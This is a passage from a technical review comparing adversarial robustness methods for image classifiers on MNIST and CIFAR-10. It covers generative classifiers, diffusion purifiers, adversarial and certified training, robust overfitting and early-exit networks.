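In a space with many dimensions, most of a point's neighbours lie at nearly the same distance from it, so the ratios of those distances are close to 1, their logarithms are small, and the estimated dimension m is large. The estimate was between 7 and 13 for MNIST and between 13 and 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on the number of neighbours k.

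Pope and colleagues generated images with a controlled number of free variables and found that networks needed more examples to learn when there were more variables. Enlarging the images without adding variables had little effect on how many examples they needed. Pope and colleagues did not attack any of these networks, so the link to robustness is an inference.

The dimension estimates are also uncertain. A second estimator gave 15 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, and a third gave 7 for both. Pope and colleagues preferred their own method, which was more accurate on generated images whose dimension they could control. But even by their estimates, CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower dimension than CIFAR-10, although its hundred classes are harder to tell apart.

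Intrinsic dimension also can't explain why saturation nearly doubled robust accuracy. At any finite saturation level, Ding and colleagues' formula is continuous and gives every pixel value its own new value, so the saturated images need exactly as many variables to describe them as the originals.

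## Why did generative classifiers hold on digits and fail on natural images?

Most image classifiers learn only what separates one class from another. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, and picks the class under which the input is most likely. In 2018 a generative classifier withstood some kinds of attack on MNIST much better than an adversarially trained network. Similar models failed on CIFAR-10, largely because a generative model has to model every pixel, and most of the variation in a photograph has nothing to do with its label.

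Image models have since improved, and researchers now use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, to defend classifiers of photographs. These defences score far higher on CIFAR-10 than the early ones, but better attacks have removed most of the protection the standard version seemed to give. All the attacks in this section change the input image, not the stored weights.

### Scoring an image under every class

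Bayes' rule gives the probability that an image x belongs to class y:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x).

Here p(x | y) is the likelihood of the image among images of class y, and p(y) is how common the class is. The last term, p(x), is the same for every class. If all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x | y).

There are good reasons to expect a generative classifier to resist attack. An ordinary network can rely on any faint feature that happens to separate the training classes, which an attacker can then alter, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image. It can also reject an input that is unlikely under every class, much as the kernel density detector did with some success on MNIST.

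### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns such a list back into an image. The encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so Schott and colleagues used it only in training. To classify an image, their method searches for the list from which each decoder can best reproduce it. It tries 8,000 random lists per digit, then improves the best one in 50 gradient steps. The score for digit y is

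ℓ(y) = max over z of [ −‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − K(z) ] + constant,

where G_y(z) is the decoder's image, σ is a fixed width and K(z) is a penalty for unusual lists. The digit with the highest score wins. They called the method analysis by synthesis.

The score changes only gradually as the image changes, so it's possible to guarantee that small enough changes won't alter the answer. Suppose the closest 3 the model can generate is at L2 distance d₃ from the input, and the closest 8 is at the larger distance d₈. A change of size ε alters each distance by at most ε, so if we ignore the penalty K, the answer can't switch from 3 to 8 while ε is below (d₈ − d₃)/2. The average guaranteed distance on the MNIST test set was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with similar clean accuracy. The guarantee depends on the search finding the closest image.

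Schott and colleagues also ran many attacks and kept the most successful one for each image. Some followed the gradient, some estimated it from the network's scores, and some used only its final decisions. They designed one attack specifically for their model. It moves the input towards the nearest image of a different digit that the model can generate. The table shows accuracy on MNIST after all the attacks.

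| MNIST network | Clean | L2, budget 1.5 | L∞, budget 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded inputs | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded inputs | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

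Without rounding, analysis by synthesis did very well against L2 and L0 attacks but had almost no protection against L∞ attacks. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an L2 distance of 8.4, and a distance of 2.3 was enough to fool the model on half the digits. Its L∞ robustness therefore came from rounding, which also halved its accuracy under L2 attacks.

The small changes that fooled the generative model often made sense to people, because the altered digit looked like something between two digits. Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until a model was at least 90% confident that it showed a particular digit. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but the generative model did not. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the generative model's search step blocks gradient computation, which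 may have given it an unfair advantage in the tests.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, compared models with human vision more directly. They generated images that two models would label differently, such as a 3 and a 7, and asked 30 people what they saw. Of nine MNIST models, analysis by synthesis agreed best with people. On CIFAR-10, the best match was a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to model their distribution. Modelling the distribution may therefore help with photographs too, though agreement with people is not the same as robustness.

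Analysis by synthesis did not work well on photographs. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, its accuracy on unperturbed images was only 54%. The image model may have been too weak, so the next step was to try a stronger one.

### An attack that always worked on CIFAR-10

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, used flow models, which convert an image into random-looking numbers through a series of reversible steps. Because every step is reversible, the model can compute the exact likelihood of an image. The usual measure is

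bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D,

where D is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means that the model predicts the pixels better. Their classifiers reached about 1 bit per dimension and 99% clean accuracy on MNIST, and about 3.5 bits and 84% on CIFAR-10.

Each classifier was combined with a detector that rejected any image whose likelihood was too low. The detector accepted every clean test image on MNIST but, with a stricter threshold, only 78.6% of them on CIFAR-10. An attack had to fool the classifier without triggering the detector, using an L2 perturbation of at most 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, about 0.13, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the success rates against two versions of each model.

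| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, ignoring the detector | 0% and 1% | 0% and 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, also trying to evade the detector | 17% and 14% | 6% and 3% |
| Boundary attack, ignoring the detector | 43% and 36% | 67% and 72% |
| Boundary attack, also trying to evade the detector | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

The boundary attack needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class, then moves step by step towards the original image while keeping the wrong label. To evade the detector as well, Fetaya and colleagues treated rejection as an eleventh class and started from a real image of another class.

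The difference in attack budgets doesn't explain the result. In raw L2 distance, the CIFAR-10 attacker had less than a tenth of the MNIST attacker's budget. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10 to fool undefended networks. Each attacker's budget was about three quarters of the average for that dataset, although the comparison uses different networks.

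But the 0% on MNIST makes the model look safer than it was. The boundary attack that ignored the detector still got past it on up to 43% of digits, so the version designed to evade the detector should have done at least as well. That version did worse because it could move only through images the detector accepted, and on MNIST the detector rejected images along the way. The datasets do differ, but by less than 0% versus 100% suggests.

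### How little the label adds to the likelihood

Training a generative model usually means maximising the likelihood of its training images and labels together. Fetaya and colleagues split the resulting loss into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

The first part of the loss is the number of bits needed to describe the image, and the second is the number needed to identify its class. A model that can't tell the classes apart can give all ten the same probability, which makes the second part log₂(10), or 3.3 bits. At 3.5 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,800 bits to describe. Ignoring the label therefore makes the loss only about 0.03% worse, so training does little to make the model classify correctly. Without extra weight on the label, the CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 56.8%. Adding that weight raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the model slightly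 worse at predicting pixels.

The same imbalance weakens the detector. Under Fetaya and colleagues' formula, a model gives a class at least 99.999% probability once the image's likelihood under that class exceeds its likelihood under every other class by about 20 bits. The average CIFAR-10 image was more than 1,400 bits inside the detector's threshold. The model can therefore misclassify an image with high confidence without the detector flagging it.

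This is also true of MNIST, where the corresponding margin was about 300 bits, so it can't be the whole explanation. The larger difference appeared when Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended one image into another from a different class. On MNIST, likelihood dropped sharply between the two digits, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had a path on which the detector accepted every blend. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs, and the detector accepted every blend from all 1,179 pairs. The boundary attack could therefore move from one class to another without producing an image the detector would reject. The blends may have been more likely because averaging two photographs smooths away fine detail, which makes the pixels easier to predict.

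Fetaya and colleagues proved that even an almost perfect model can have this weakness. In their artificial example, nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell around a ball, and a small share lies inside the ball. Class B lies far away, except for a share inside the same ball that is much smaller than A's. The model describes B exactly but spreads A evenly over the ball and shell. In many dimensions the shell has almost all of that volume, so this is very nearly correct. But the model gives A almost no probability inside the ball, and wrongly labels everything there as B. An attacker can push an example of A a short distance inwards, which changes its label and raises its likelihood.

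### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST both to classify and to model, so either difficulty could have caused the failure. To separate the two, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph, leaving the pixels that identify the digit unchanged. They also blurred some backgrounds to make them easier to model.

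| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

The model still recognised 98% of the digits on unblurred photographs, but blends of two such images behaved like blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. The failure therefore doesn't require images that are hard to classify. Fetaya and colleagues blame variation that the label doesn't explain. Someone who knows that an MNIST image shows a 7 can predict most of its pixels, but someone who knows that a photograph shows a cat can predict little about the cat's pose, its position or what is behind it. The link to successful attacks is strong but indirect, because the experiment tested blends, which reveal the route that the boundary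 attack uses, rather than the attack itself.

### Defense-GAN on the two datasets

A generative model can also clean up an image before an ordinary network classifies it. Defense-GAN does this by replacing the input with the closest image its generator can produce. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) tested it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the same settings, using FGSM examples made on a substitute network. When they raised the maximum perturbation from 0.1 to 0.3, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST, but from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST. They warned that the defence depends on how well the generator can represent the data.

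Samangouei and colleagues gave no results for CIFAR-10, but *Defense-VAE* (2018) reports results from another team that ran their code on it. Average accuracy under white-box attacks was 41.0%, compared with 97.4% on MNIST. Under black-box attacks it was 16.3%, only about four points higher than with no defence, compared with 91.7% on MNIST.

Part of this drop comes from an unfair test, because the FGSM attacks used a budget of 0.3 on both datasets, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. But the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget, and accuracy under it still averaged about 37% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on MNIST. The white-box accuracies are too high, since the white-box attacks did less damage than the black-box ones. Athalye and colleagues had already cut the accuracy on MNIST to 55% with a stronger attack.

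The generator was a large part of the problem on photographs. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that Defense-GAN's rebuilt images lost the features needed for classification, so people could no longer recognise the object. This left open whether the same idea would work with a generator that could produce good photographs.

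### Diffusion models as classifiers

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate original images from copies with varying amounts of random noise added. It can generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

It can also act as a generative classifier. The method adds noise to the input and asks the model to restore it ten times, each time telling the model to assume a different class. The correct class should give the best restoration. As *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) sets out, the score for class y is

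s(y) = −(1/DT) Σ w_t · E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖², summed over T noise levels.

Here x_t is the image with noise of strength σ_t, h is the model's estimate of the original, E is an average over random noise, and w_t is the weight given to that noise level. These weights may partly explain the advantage over flow models. Strong noise hides fine detail, so a designer can choose how much the score depends on overall shape by setting the weights.

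*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several adaptive attacks at the usual budget of 8/255. That was 4.77 points above the best adversarially trained network at the time, although the diffusion model had never trained on attacked images. Analysis by synthesis with rounding reached a similar 77% at MNIST's usual budget, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the attacks were different. Still, the CIFAR-10 result shows that a generative classifier for photographs does not have to fail outright.

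### Diffusion models as purifiers

More researchers have used diffusion models as purifiers, in the same role as Defense-GAN's generator. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise should drown out the attacker's changes, but too much destroys the features that identify the object. In *ADBM* (2024), raising the number of noise steps from 100 to 150 on CIFAR-10 increased robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9%.

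Those robust accuracies came from an attack that used the full gradient of the purifier. Earlier tests did not, because computing it through dozens of denoising steps takes too much memory. DiffPure's original evaluation approximated the gradient, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether that was a strong enough test. Other teams used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, treating the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works for blurring or JPEG compression but not for diffusion, because diffusion considerably alters even clean images. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack also failed against these purifiers because of vanishing gradients, memory limits and randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*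 (2024) computed exact gradients, averaged them over the random noise, and found that DiffPure and a similar purifier were less robust than first reported.

Randomness caused a separate error. A purifier draws new noise each time, so the same image may fool the classifier on one attempt and not on another. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing each image once underestimates the risk if an attacker can resubmit it. If an image fools the classifier 10% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

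Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected both kinds of error. They found bugs in earlier gradient code, including a rounding difference that made the backward computation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. They averaged the gradient over up to 128 random draws on CIFAR-10, and counted an attack as successful if any of several purified copies fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. They also proved that an accurate gradient attack steers the denoiser, which is itself a neural network, into producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

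Taking a majority vote over many purified copies of an image restored part of the protection against attacks within a norm budget. Kassis and colleagues then used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which the purifier is less likely to remove. These changes reduced accuracy to about 0% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack is designed to keep the image looking similar to a human viewer, not to stay within the usual L∞ limit, so this result doesn't mean that robust accuracy at 8/255 is zero.

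### Did better image models close the gap?

Current purifiers keep more than 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so better image models have largely solved the problem that spoiled Defense-GAN's pictures of objects. They have only partly closed the robustness gap. The standard diffusion purifier does not withstand attacks. Some newer designs do, but they have been tested mostly by their own inventors.

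These newer purifiers adjust the image repeatedly until the diffusion model makes little further correction. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) combine estimates from different noise levels, using strong noise for the overall shape and weak noise for detail. Their earlier method, AAOpt, adds a model of what attackers' changes usually look like, and the two methods can be used together. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The PGD and AutoAttack columns use a budget of 8/255, and the smooth attack is the one from *DiffBreak*.

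| Defence | PGD, approximate gradient | AutoAttack, full gradient | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 51.3% | not given | 0.0% (a later version) |
| Score-Opt | 65.0% | 74.2% | not given |
| AAOpt | 85.1% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| TARO | 88.3% | 71.1% | not given |
| TARO with AAOpt | 86.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% |

The best adversarially trained network in the same PGD comparison had 66.0% robust accuracy, so 87.5% would be a large improvement. But TARO alone lost 17 points when the attack used the full gradient. Score-Opt, an older purifier of the same general type, scored nine points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which suggests that AutoAttack, supposedly the stronger attack, was not always stronger. The AutoAttack results also come from only 128 images, so the 87.5% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and the smooth attack used only 64 images in each of three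 trials.

The choice of attack matters more than any of these differences between purifiers. In Wesego and Rooshenas' comparisons, DiffPure scored 81.4% under Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation and 51.3% under PGD, with the same budget and type of classifier. A high score under the weaker attack is therefore little evidence that a purifier works.

*NADD* (2026) reports record clean and robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet's larger photographs, ahead of both earlier purifiers and adversarial training. A typical test of this kind, described in *MANI-Pure* (2025), uses 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 4/255 and the standard version of AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues found that AutoAttack becomes much more effective against purifiers once its gradients are accurate, so a record like this depends on how carefully the testers computed those gradients.

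## How much protection do methods that work on both datasets keep?

Adversarial training protects networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it works much better on MNIST. Under the same standard attack at the usual budgets, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 networks have a robust accuracy of 88.5% on MNIST and 44.0% on CIFAR-10. The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has since reached 73.7%, helped by larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic training images. Certified training also works on both datasets, but at the usual CIFAR-10 budget it lowers clean accuracy by 37 points. All the attacks in this section change the input image, not the stored weights.

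### Why the early figures cannot be subtracted

Mądry and colleagues first reported robust accuracies of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, a gap of 43.5 points, but their attack on MNIST was more thorough. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran the same attack, AutoAttack, on both networks and got the 88.5% and 44.0% above. That gap is 44.5 points, so the strength of the attack explains almost none of it.

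The type of network doesn't explain the gap either. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) used PGD to train the same convolutional network, CNN7, on each dataset. The gap was even larger, with robust accuracy of 93.8% on MNIST and 35.9% on CIFAR-10.

The choice of budget matters much more. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) reports that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, had 0.02% accuracy under PGD at 0.4. If researchers had settled on 0.4 as the usual MNIST budget, results from the same two networks would have made adversarial training appear to work on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST.

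The networks also differ in clean accuracy, so the fairer comparison is on the images each one classified correctly before the attack. At these budgets, the MNIST network still classified about 90% of those images correctly under AutoAttack, and the CIFAR-10 network about 51%.

### How the CIFAR-10 record rose from 44% to 74%

The table tracks the record using entries from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, all attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255. WideResNet is a common type of deep network. The first number in each name is the network's depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider than standard its layers are.

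| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10's own 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.2% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |
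| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Extra images brought a large part of the gain. In 2020, one team trained the same type of network with and without extra images, and the images added almost nine points. The best entry that lists no extra images of any kind reaches only 58.1%. Image quality matters too, since 50 million images from a good diffusion model gave a better result than 100 million from older generators, although the training recipes also differed.

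Larger networks also helped. In the 2021 work with 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy rose from 58.6% with a small ResNet-18 to 63.4% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.1% with a WideResNet-70-16.

The 2024 network was still first on the ranking in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). A method called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's hidden features, appeared to raise the record to 75.3%, but an adaptive attack cut that to 73.1%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, none published after 2024. The record may therefore have lasted because of a lack of new entries as well as a lack of progress.

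Researchers could have learned from MNIST that larger networks help. Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny MNIST network and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions could learn the task from clean images, but when trained against PGD, they gave every image the same label. Larger networks did better on both datasets.

The benefit of extra images would have been much harder to see on MNIST, where Ding and colleagues needed fewer than half of the training images to reach the best robust accuracy. There was also little accuracy left to gain. The best MNIST network that Croce and Hein list has 96.3% robust accuracy, so it could improve by at most 3.7 points, whereas the extra photographs added nine points on CIFAR-10.

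### Robust overfitting

Extra images help on CIFAR-10 partly because adversarial training on a small set can go on too long. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked and then fell while robust accuracy on the training images kept improving, which they called robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, and researchers usually let it run as long as they can.

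The table gives robust accuracy on test images under L∞ attacks, at a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the others.

| Dataset | At its best | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Rice and colleagues did not include MNIST. But Schmidt and colleagues' MNIST network did almost as well on new attacked digits as on its training digits, so there was little overfitting. Someone who developed a training schedule on MNIST would have had no reason to stop training early, and could have lost eight points by using the same schedule on CIFAR-10.

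Robust overfitting also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement over ordinary adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that its robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same attack when they stopped it at its best point. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains from newer methods.

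Choosing the stopping point with 1,000 held-back training images worked almost as well as choosing it with the test set, which would be cheating. On a smaller network, the two approaches gave 53.1% and 53.3%. Used alone, none of the other methods tried (penalising large weights, masking parts of the images and blending images together) beat early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs raised the figure to 59.8%, which fits the theory that robust learning needs more data.

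### Could a CIFAR-10 network reach 100%?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained the record network, also estimated how far the same approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

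Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E stays the same.

The formula showed that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images for the amount of computation. Using the same amount, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computation, they reached 73.7%.

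The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so this prediction extrapolates the formula by almost nine powers of ten. The exact limit of 90% is therefore less certain than the conclusion that scaling alone is impractical.

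Three members of Bartoldson's team then classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their network got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time. If they would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

Using these answers and GPT-4's, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people picked the same wrong class as the network. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

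The 90.46% does not measure human robustness to attack, because it comes from only three researchers on one team and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than the researchers. But the invalid images show that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a small photograph depicts, so a perfect score at that budget is not a sensible target.

### Certified training

Adversarially trained networks are very hard to certify. Mao and colleagues gave a verification program up to 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten images for any of their adversarially trained networks, even on MNIST. Certified training instead produces networks whose robustness a program can prove.

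The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the possible range of every number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a small network computes y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and both inputs can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Their sum lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2, and so does y. This proves that y is never negative. In a classifier, the same calculation can prove that the correct class always has the highest score. Training then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within these ranges.

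The ranges are often too wide because IBP ignores how numbers in the network depend on each other. If two units both equal x, and x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP gives it a range from −2 to 2. A convex relaxation tightens the ranges by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, but networks trained with tighter relaxations usually perform worse. Researchers attribute this to the tighter bounds jumping abruptly as the weights change, which makes training difficult.

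Most newer methods combine IBP with PGD. SABR applies IBP only to a small region around an adversarial example. TAPS uses IBP for the early layers and PGD for the later ones, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. MTL-IBP simply mixes the two training losses:

L = (1 − τ) · L_PGD + τ · L_IBP,

where τ sets the weight on the provable bound. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with six methods, tuned each one carefully, and checked the results with the same verifier. The table gives certified accuracy as a share of all test images. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

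| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP (adds a convex relaxation) | 93.90% | 57.11% | 32.59% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 93.68% | 63.61% | 35.34% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 93.95% | 61.27% | 35.25% | 21.58% |
| STAPS | 93.64% | 64.21% | 35.11% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 93.90% | 64.41% | 35.41% | 27.73% |

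On MNIST, the guarantee comes with little loss of accuracy. The network trained with TAPS had 98.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% after ordinary training, and its 94.0% certified accuracy was within about a point of the best adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, MTL-IBP lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 54.3%. An adversarially trained network kept 79.0% clean accuracy and had 42.5% accuracy under attack, but without a guarantee.

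IBP loses clean accuracy partly because it tightly restricts the network's weights to make its loose bounds accurate. Many units then stop responding to any image. On MNIST at the larger budget, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more units active than plain IBP and retained higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at its larger budget, none of the certified methods did this.

Researchers have since tried to improve these results by training the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) matches the teacher's hidden features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches its class probabilities, and reports up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than feature matching in the same set-up. Both papers report improvements on standard benchmarks,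 so the best figures for ordinary networks are now probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

Lipschitz networks limit how much the output can change when the input changes. Suppose no class score can move by more than K times the size of the perturbation, and attacks are limited to perturbations of size ε. If the top score leads by more than 2Kε, no allowed attack can change the answer. De Palma notes that specialised networks of this kind have the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

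*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) applies this approach to small networks on both datasets, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. These budgets are the usual ones for L2 attacks, so the results are not comparable with those in the table. Certified accuracy depended on how the certifier allowed for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. It ranged from 95.2% to 95.4% on MNIST and from 17.0% to 36.0% on CIFAR-10, so the effect of rounding errors would have looked negligible in a test on MNIST alone.

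### Do the datasets rank methods in the same order?

Mao and colleagues' results are a good test of this because the network and verifier stayed the same. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six methods, six rank in the same order on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, eight rank in the opposite order, and one is tied on MNIST, so the MNIST ranking predicts the CIFAR-10 ranking no better than chance. STAPS came last on MNIST and second on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used MNIST to choose a method would have picked TAPS and given up three percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

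The MNIST ranking is unreliable mainly because the scores are close. The best method beat the worst by only 0.31 points, or 31 digits out of 10,000. All six methods certified the same 9,180 digits and all six failed to certify another 452, so the ranking depends on the remaining 368. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best and worst methods are more than eight points apart.

But the methods don't always differ much on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, five of the six are within 0.3 points of each other, and plain IBP rises from last place to third. Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST, too, newer methods lose much of their advantage over IBP at large budgets. The budget can therefore change a ranking as much as the dataset does.

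MNIST gives a more useful ranking when the methods differ more. Seven training methods appear in both Croce and Hein's MNIST and CIFAR-10 lists. If networks trained on extra data are left out, the two lists rank 16 of the 21 pairs of methods in the same order, and the same two methods come first and second on both. A fast training method by Wong and colleagues changes position the most, from last on MNIST to fourth on CIFAR-10. However, the CIFAR-10 networks vary in size, so their order partly reflects the network rather than the method.

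### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Robust accuracy can fall sharply even between two sets of small photographs. The 2023 method that reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 reaches 42.7% on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, but the perturbation budget, type of network and number of synthetic images are the same.

By 2024, the best networks on ImageNet had reached almost 60% accuracy under AutoAttack. The figure for CIFAR-10 is 73.7%, but the two are hard to compare because the attacker on ImageNet has only half the budget and the pictures fall into a thousand classes instead of ten. Researchers have also tried fewer methods on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* counts 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench, less than a third of the number for CIFAR-10.

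Small improvements on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other datasets. MeanSparse raised one network's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 from 71.1% to 72.1%, but raised the best ImageNet score by less than 0.1 points. The CIFAR-10 gain was also misleading, because an adaptive attack reduced the modified network's accuracy to 68.9%.

The synthetic data behind the CIFAR-10 record would also be hard to match on ImageNet. The record used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the same ratio would require more than 7 billion synthetic images, each far larger than a CIFAR-10 image. ImageNet may need a smaller multiple because it starts with more real photographs, but the severe overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured suggests that its own images are not enough.

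CIFAR-10 can be a much better guide than MNIST to which certified methods will work best on larger photographs. In Mao and colleagues' results, 12 of the 15 pairs of methods rank in the same order on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 as on TinyImageNet at 1/255, including the top two methods. With CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only seven pairs do, so researchers who want to predict results on larger photographs have to choose the perturbation budget as carefully as the dataset.

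## How do early-exit networks treat easy, hard and attacked inputs?

An early-exit network can produce an answer before running all its layers. Easy images usually leave after a few layers and hard ones go further, which lowers average computation. In one early design, 94% of MNIST digits left at the first exit, compared with 42% or 66% of CIFAR-10 photographs, depending on the network.

There is only weak evidence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that having several exits makes a network harder to attack, as some researchers hoped. Extra exits also give the attacker a new target, because small changes to an easy image can stop it from exiting early and force it through the whole network. Unless noted otherwise, the attacks in this section change the input image, not the stored weights.

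### How an image leaves early

To build an early-exit network, a designer attaches small internal classifiers to some of the hidden layers. Each one turns its layer's output into a probability for every class. The image passes through the layers in order and leaves at the first exit i where

max p_i(c | x) > q, taking the maximum over all classes c.

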